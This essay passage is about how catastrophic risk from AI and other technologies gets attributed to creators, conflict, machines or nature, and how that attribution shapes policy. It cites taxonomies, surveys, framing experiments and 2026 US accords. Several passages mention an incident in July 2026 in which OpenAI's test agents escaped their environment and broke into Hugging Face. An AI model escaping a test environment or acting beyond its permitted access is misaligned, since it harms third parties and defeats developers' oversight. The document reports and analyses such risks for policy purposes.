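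People whose work changes a situation in this way have an excuse, because no single decision of theirs causes the harm. The excuse is good for the engineers who laid the tracks decades before 1914. It is much weaker for a company that sells a missile-finding system to a government, because the effect on the other side is easy to foresee and is part of what the government is paying for. Almost any technology changes somebody's incentives, so the category of "structure" is useful only when it refers to a particular pressure, as in the railway example.

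### Critch and Russell's six types

TASRA, a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts large-scale risks from AI into six types by accountability. The types depend on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately.

1. Many people build the technology, and none of them is uniquely accountable for it.
2. A system that nobody expected to matter much has a large harmful effect, for example after leaking from a laboratory.
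3. A system that its creators expected to have a large good effect turns out to do harm.
4. Creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
5. Criminals create AI to hurt people.
6. States use AI in war or to control their own citizens.

Of these schemes, Critch and Russell's is the most informative about creators. Its second and third types raise the question of what creators could have foreseen, and the fourth is close to recklessness. The machine itself is not the accountable party in any of the types. Critch and Russell meant the list to be exhaustive, so an AI system that seizes power has to come under one of the six, depending on what people did to let it happen. To illustrate the first type, they imagine companies run by AI, each doing what its owners wanted. The companies trade mostly with one another, faster than any person can follow, until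 they are using up resources that people need to live.

However, nobody can classify an event this way without knowing what its creators were thinking. The attack on Hugging Face belongs to the second type if OpenAI's managers believed that the test was sealed off, and to the fourth if they knew that the monitoring was poor and went ahead to save time. This is a sensible way to sort blame after an investigation, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to act before one.

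### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom focuses on the world that receives inventions rather than on the inventors. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

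Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that it would be harder than that. If it had been this easy, the few people in any large population who want to destroy cities would have done so.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop their citizens from doing things nearly everyone disapproves of, no authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives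 vary widely. Bostrom thinks that restraining invention would rarely be enough, so he considers much stronger policing and global government, including devices that would monitor everybody all the time. He does not recommend such devices outright, and he acknowledges that they could entrench a tyranny. If that tyranny were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

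The urn analogy fits Otto Hahn's position in 1938, but not that of most creators. A person who draws a ball from an urn has no influence over its colour, whereas an engineer designs the product and can build in safeguards, such as screening DNA orders. Some creators also choose what to develop, as Fritz Haber did with poison gas.

### Kemp's few powerful groups

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and earlier articles that a few powerful groups, mainly armed forces and their suppliers, fossil-fuel companies and large technology firms, produce most catastrophic risk. He therefore objects to saying that "humanity" is doing this to itself. Most people have never voted on building a hydrogen bomb or a superintelligence, and many would say no if asked.

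His claim is well supported for nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems. If the leaders of these states and companies agreed to stop, they would at least delay most of the danger, which no other group so small could do.

Climate change fits his claim less well. According to a widely quoted 2017 report, a hundred fossil-fuel producers accounted for 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse-gas emissions since 1988. But about nine-tenths of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. The same emissions could also be attributed to drivers and power stations, which is the 200 per cent problem again. States also own many of the hundred producers, and some of those states answer to voters who want cheap petrol.

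Another objection is that the powerful groups compete, so a general or a chief executive who stops may lose his place to a rival. If so, the structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe produces the risk as much as the people at the top do. Kemp can reply that the same people built much of that structure and lobby to keep it. But his claim may become less true as biotechnology gets cheaper, because the groups able to start a pandemic will become smaller, poorer and more numerous, and Torres's loners will matter more than Kemp's elites. Even then, most of the creators who made the technology cheap will have worked for large institutions.

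### What the AI Risk Repository counts

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) records what other writers have identified as the causes of AI risks. Of the 1,725 risks it collects from 74 published frameworks, 1,480 were described in enough detail to classify by who or what was said to cause the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The frameworks attributed 42 per cent of the risks to an AI system and 38 per cent to people. The remaining 21 per cent were classed as "Other", which covers harms that arise from people and AI together and cases where the writer did not make the cause clear.

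These figures do not prove that AI systems cause more of the danger than people do. The researchers followed each framework's own description without checking whether it was correct. They also did not record how likely or severe each risk was, so minor bias in a chatbot counts as much as the end of the world. A writer who splits one danger into ten entries also counts ten times as much as one who lists it once.

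The shares add up to about 100 per cent only because each risk had to go under one heading. The July attack could go under any of the three, depending on how it is described. The cause is an AI system in "Agents escape from a test and break into a company", but people in "A developer switches off the filters and fails to monitor its agents". A description that mentioned both would belong under "Other". Slattery and his co-authors acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems together, and add that the frameworks seldom describe how.

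The repository is good evidence of how people write about AI risk. Its frameworks place 62 per cent of the risks after a system's release and only 13 per cent before it; the rest are unclear or span both. So they mostly describe harm that appears once customers have the system, even where the developer's decisions in training made it possible. Slattery and colleagues warn that this focus could lead people to overlook threats that arise during development. OpenAI, for example, had not yet released the models behind the July attack.

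## How naming the source of a risk changes priorities

A regulator who believes the harm from AI arises after release will write rules for the companies that use it, while one who traces the harm to training will send inspectors to the laboratories that train it. Naming a broader source, such as creators, war, autonomous machines or nature, can change priorities in the same way.

An AI system built to detect missile launches could raise a false alarm and lead a president to fire back. People who blame the system's creators will want governments to license the firms that build such systems, auditors to examine the firms' work, and engineers to refuse to do it. People who blame conflict between states will want arms control, such as a treaty that keeps AI out of launch decisions. People who blame the machine will want technical research into why such systems go wrong and how to catch their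 mistakes. People who think nuclear war, like an earthquake, cannot be prevented will recommend detection and preparedness, including public warning systems, shelters and stored food.

A government could do some of each, but money spent on one can't be spent on another. Starting with whoever is most to blame can be a bad way to set a budget, even if it is tempting.

### Blame and leverage

Blame depends on what somebody did and what they knew. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort directed at one party would reduce the risk. A party can bear much of the blame but offer little leverage, or the reverse.

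Suppose a dictator's scientists have engineered a virus that has a 2 per cent chance of escaping in the next ten years and killing 50 million people. The expected loss is a million lives. A foundation could spend $100 million on a campaign to make the dictator close the laboratory. The campaign would have a 1 per cent chance of working, so it would save 10,000 lives on average. The foundation could instead spend the money helping neighbouring countries detect outbreaks and make vaccines faster, which would cut the death toll by a fifth and save 200,000 lives on average. Helping the neighbours would do twenty times as much good, even though they have done nothing wrong and the dictator is by far the most to blame.

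Now suppose a firm has sold DNA-making machines to 10,000 laboratories and, to save money, left out the software that blocks the production of dangerous viruses. The expected loss is again a million lives. Adding the software to every machine would cost $20 million and halve the risk, saving 25,000 lives per million dollars. Inspecting all the buyers would cost $200 million and cut the risk by a quarter, saving 1,250 lives per million dollars. This time it is most effective to focus on the guiltiest party, because the firm made one careless decision that affects every machine and can still reverse it.

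Creators often have this kind of leverage while they control the design, but lose it once the design is public, no matter how much blame they deserve.

Blame still matters for who should pay, and liability rules mostly determine that. The money should then go where it would reduce the risk most. The firm ought to buy the missing software itself, and if the dictator had money in foreign banks, his neighbours could fairly ask a court to spend it on vaccines.

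Blaming people can also change what they do, because they fear disgrace and prison. If the campaign against the dictator had a 30 per cent chance of success, it would save 300,000 lives on average, more than the vaccines would. And if countries always paid to protect themselves from reckless people and never tried to stop them, the next dictator would learn that his neighbours will cover the cost.

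### What 272 experts were rating

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert mainly rated the ones they knew about. The results could be mistaken for proof that experts blame developers.

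For most of the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility. They gave members of the public affected by AI only 2 or 3, although they rated this group and users among the most vulnerable to AI.

However, the experts were asked about responsibility for *addressing* each risk, and the definition combined three things: how far a party ought to lead the effort (obligation), whether it had the skills and resources (capability), and how far it contributed to the harm (causal influence). They gave one score for all three, so a 5 could mean that developers created the danger, that they employ the people best able to remove it, or that they should act first. The study therefore can't show that experts blame developers. Governments scored about as highly as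 developers although they train few of the models, which suggests that many experts were thinking about who should act or who could. One participant compared AI developers to social media platforms and called the platforms "the best point of intervention", which is about where action would be most effective.

The survey also doesn't show where precautions would do the most good, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which ones would work or what they would cost. They did ask the experts to imagine that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years (for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, and from about 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers. But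 each expert had to guess what the efforts would be, so the steeper fall for competition doesn't prove that a dollar does more good there. The participants, some of whom had volunteered, were also specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than most people.

### Does talk of rogue AI excuse the makers?

The framing that names the machine as the source of risk has attracted the most criticism, including the complaint that it excuses companies. An expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not "evil AI". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, warns that such descriptions can obscure the human decisions behind a system.

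Hou, Hao and colleagues tested part of this complaint in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They described harms involving AI to Americans, who ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same facts without the human-like wording. Among 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

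A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they held developers about as responsible as before. The evidence for that last result is moderate, because the data were about three times as likely if the articles had no effect on the developers' ranking as if they had one. The loss of confidence in testing could make it harder for such warnings to win support for technical safety research, since much of that research consists of tests.

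The experiment has a weakness as a test of whether firms escape blame. The list that participants ranked always included the developer, which gave them a reminder that readers of a news story about a rogue AI may not get. People can judge the developer severely when they think of it. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments on AI and bank hacking, participants thought the developer had been better able to foresee the crime than the user who ordered it. The simplest way for journalists to remind readers of the developer is to name the company.

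### Does it distract from present harms?

The other complaint, made by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is that making extinction by AI a global priority must take time and money from work on surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs, which they consider far more likely to hurt people. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, they argue, and researchers can study only so many problems. One of the four is a vice president of Google, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* made a similar argument, as did the House of Lords. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear of extinction reflects the concerns of rich countries, while Kenya, for example, has already suffered from online misinformation.

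*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

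A commentary called *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim is simply untrue. People can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but the time a legislature spends on one bill is unavailable for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise notes that the experiments don't show how institutions divide their funding and attention.

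*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions an earlier step in the distraction argument, the critics' claim that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. A simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried about extinction.

The two sets of worries also compete less than either side tends to suggest. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated lies leave people unable to agree on basic facts, for example, governments will handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis less well. Loss of control is also already causing harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Research on keeping agents inside their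 test environments would have helped Hugging Face that month, whatever its effect on humanity's long-term prospects.

Sometimes, though, a remedy for one risk makes another worse. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but would also make models harder for outsiders to examine and could help large firms gain a monopoly. Evidence that the public can worry about both kinds of risk doesn't resolve this conflict.

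Their comparison with asteroids is less persuasive. They say that society rightly spends little on preventing an impact because one is so unlikely. But in 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and NASA had done so by about 2011, mostly on a budget of a few million dollars a year. A danger can be too unlikely to be a top priority and still be worth a modest sum, if that sum can achieve a lot.

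### Objections to blaming creators, conflict or nature

Blaming creators also overlooks some sources of risk. If a law stops private firms from writing missile-guidance software, a defence ministry can write its own. Kemp, who thinks a few powerful groups produce most catastrophic risk, counts armed forces among them. A ministry that funds a weapon's development is one of its creators, but rules for creators don't cover those who buy the technology once it exists. Those buyers need separate rules, such as export controls.

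Blame can also make creators less candid. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her memo about a faulty safeguard may decide not to write it. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976. Pilots who break a rule unintentionally and report it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. AI companies could get similar protection for promptly reporting near misses and be treated more harshly for hiding them. This protection would not need to include immunity for the harm itself.

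A third worry is that people who look for culprits will neglect hazards that nobody made, such as a virus that jumps from bats to people. Holding creators responsible doesn't prevent anyone from preparing for natural disasters, but a habit of looking for culprits could draw attention away from them, which could be harmful. Many of the best precautions don't depend on who is to blame. Monitoring sewage for new viruses helps whether a virus comes from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist, and nobody has to settle the origin of Covid-19 before paying for it.

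Blaming a risk on conflict between states can backfire because it supports two opposite policies. It can justify limiting weapons to prevent war, or building them faster so that an enemy doesn't get them first. Supporters of arms control can point out that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, partly because of treaties between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed those treaties without agreeing on who was to blame for the Cold War.

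Treating a man-made danger as a natural one is convenient for the people creating it. A town below a cracked dam should have sirens and an evacuation plan, but the owner still has to repair the dam. Preparedness is also least useful in the worst cases. Stored food, for example, would do little against a superintelligent system trying to kill everyone.

### What moves people to act

Campaigners have tested which warnings people find most compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked lowest. Most of the team worked for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had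 a practical reason to get the answer right. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that the top-ranked message would bring anyone to a protest, or that people who read about extinction cared less than people who read nothing.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it. This is a correlation, and the causation may run either way, since someone who already dislikes technology companies might be quicker to believe their products are dangerous.

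None of these studies directly tests whether naming the source of a risk changes priorities. Such a test would describe the same hazard to four groups, attribute it to a different source for each (creators, conflict, the machine or nature), and ask each group to divide a budget among licensing, arms control, safety research and preparedness. Without one, the claim that naming a source changes spending rests mainly on argument and on what governments have done.

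### The accord, the state laws and the hotline

The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with the leaders of six technology companies on 29 September 2026 treats creators as the people who should act. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is forward-looking responsibility, because the companies promise future action without admitting anything about their past conduct.

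The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. This makes sensible use of the companies' position, because few other parties can inspect a model during training. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Saeri and colleagues also doubt that voluntary action will be enough while developers are racing one another.

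On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines don't make it illegal for a company to break its promises, but they make it easier to tell when one has.

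State laws also target creators, but they carry penalties. California's 2025 law on the most capable models requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they use outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. As passed, the law did not require an independent audit. A state that required one would go further than the accord, because a company could not drop the audit when the findings became inconvenient.

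The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework* describes an order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and sought to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order's stated justification is American dominance in AI, which is the version of the conflict framing used to argue for building faster. Part of the job of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, fits the same framing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force is supposed to keep America in the lead and, within 120 days, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its name comes from another order, which tells officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".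 Nobody seems to have tested whether the new term makes people more or less worried.

The agreement with China is closer to arms control, though it does not limit what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different names for the talks but agree that they will cover the risks and benefits of AI, and that there will be a channel for reporting incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A former American official quoted in VOA's *US,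 China plan AI incident channel* thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Even so, the channel could do a lot of good for little money. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the government concerned would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a call from the other government might prevent needless retaliation. The call doesn't require either government to accept blame, but it does depend on what creators disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its agents were responsible, so it couldn't have reported their role sooner.
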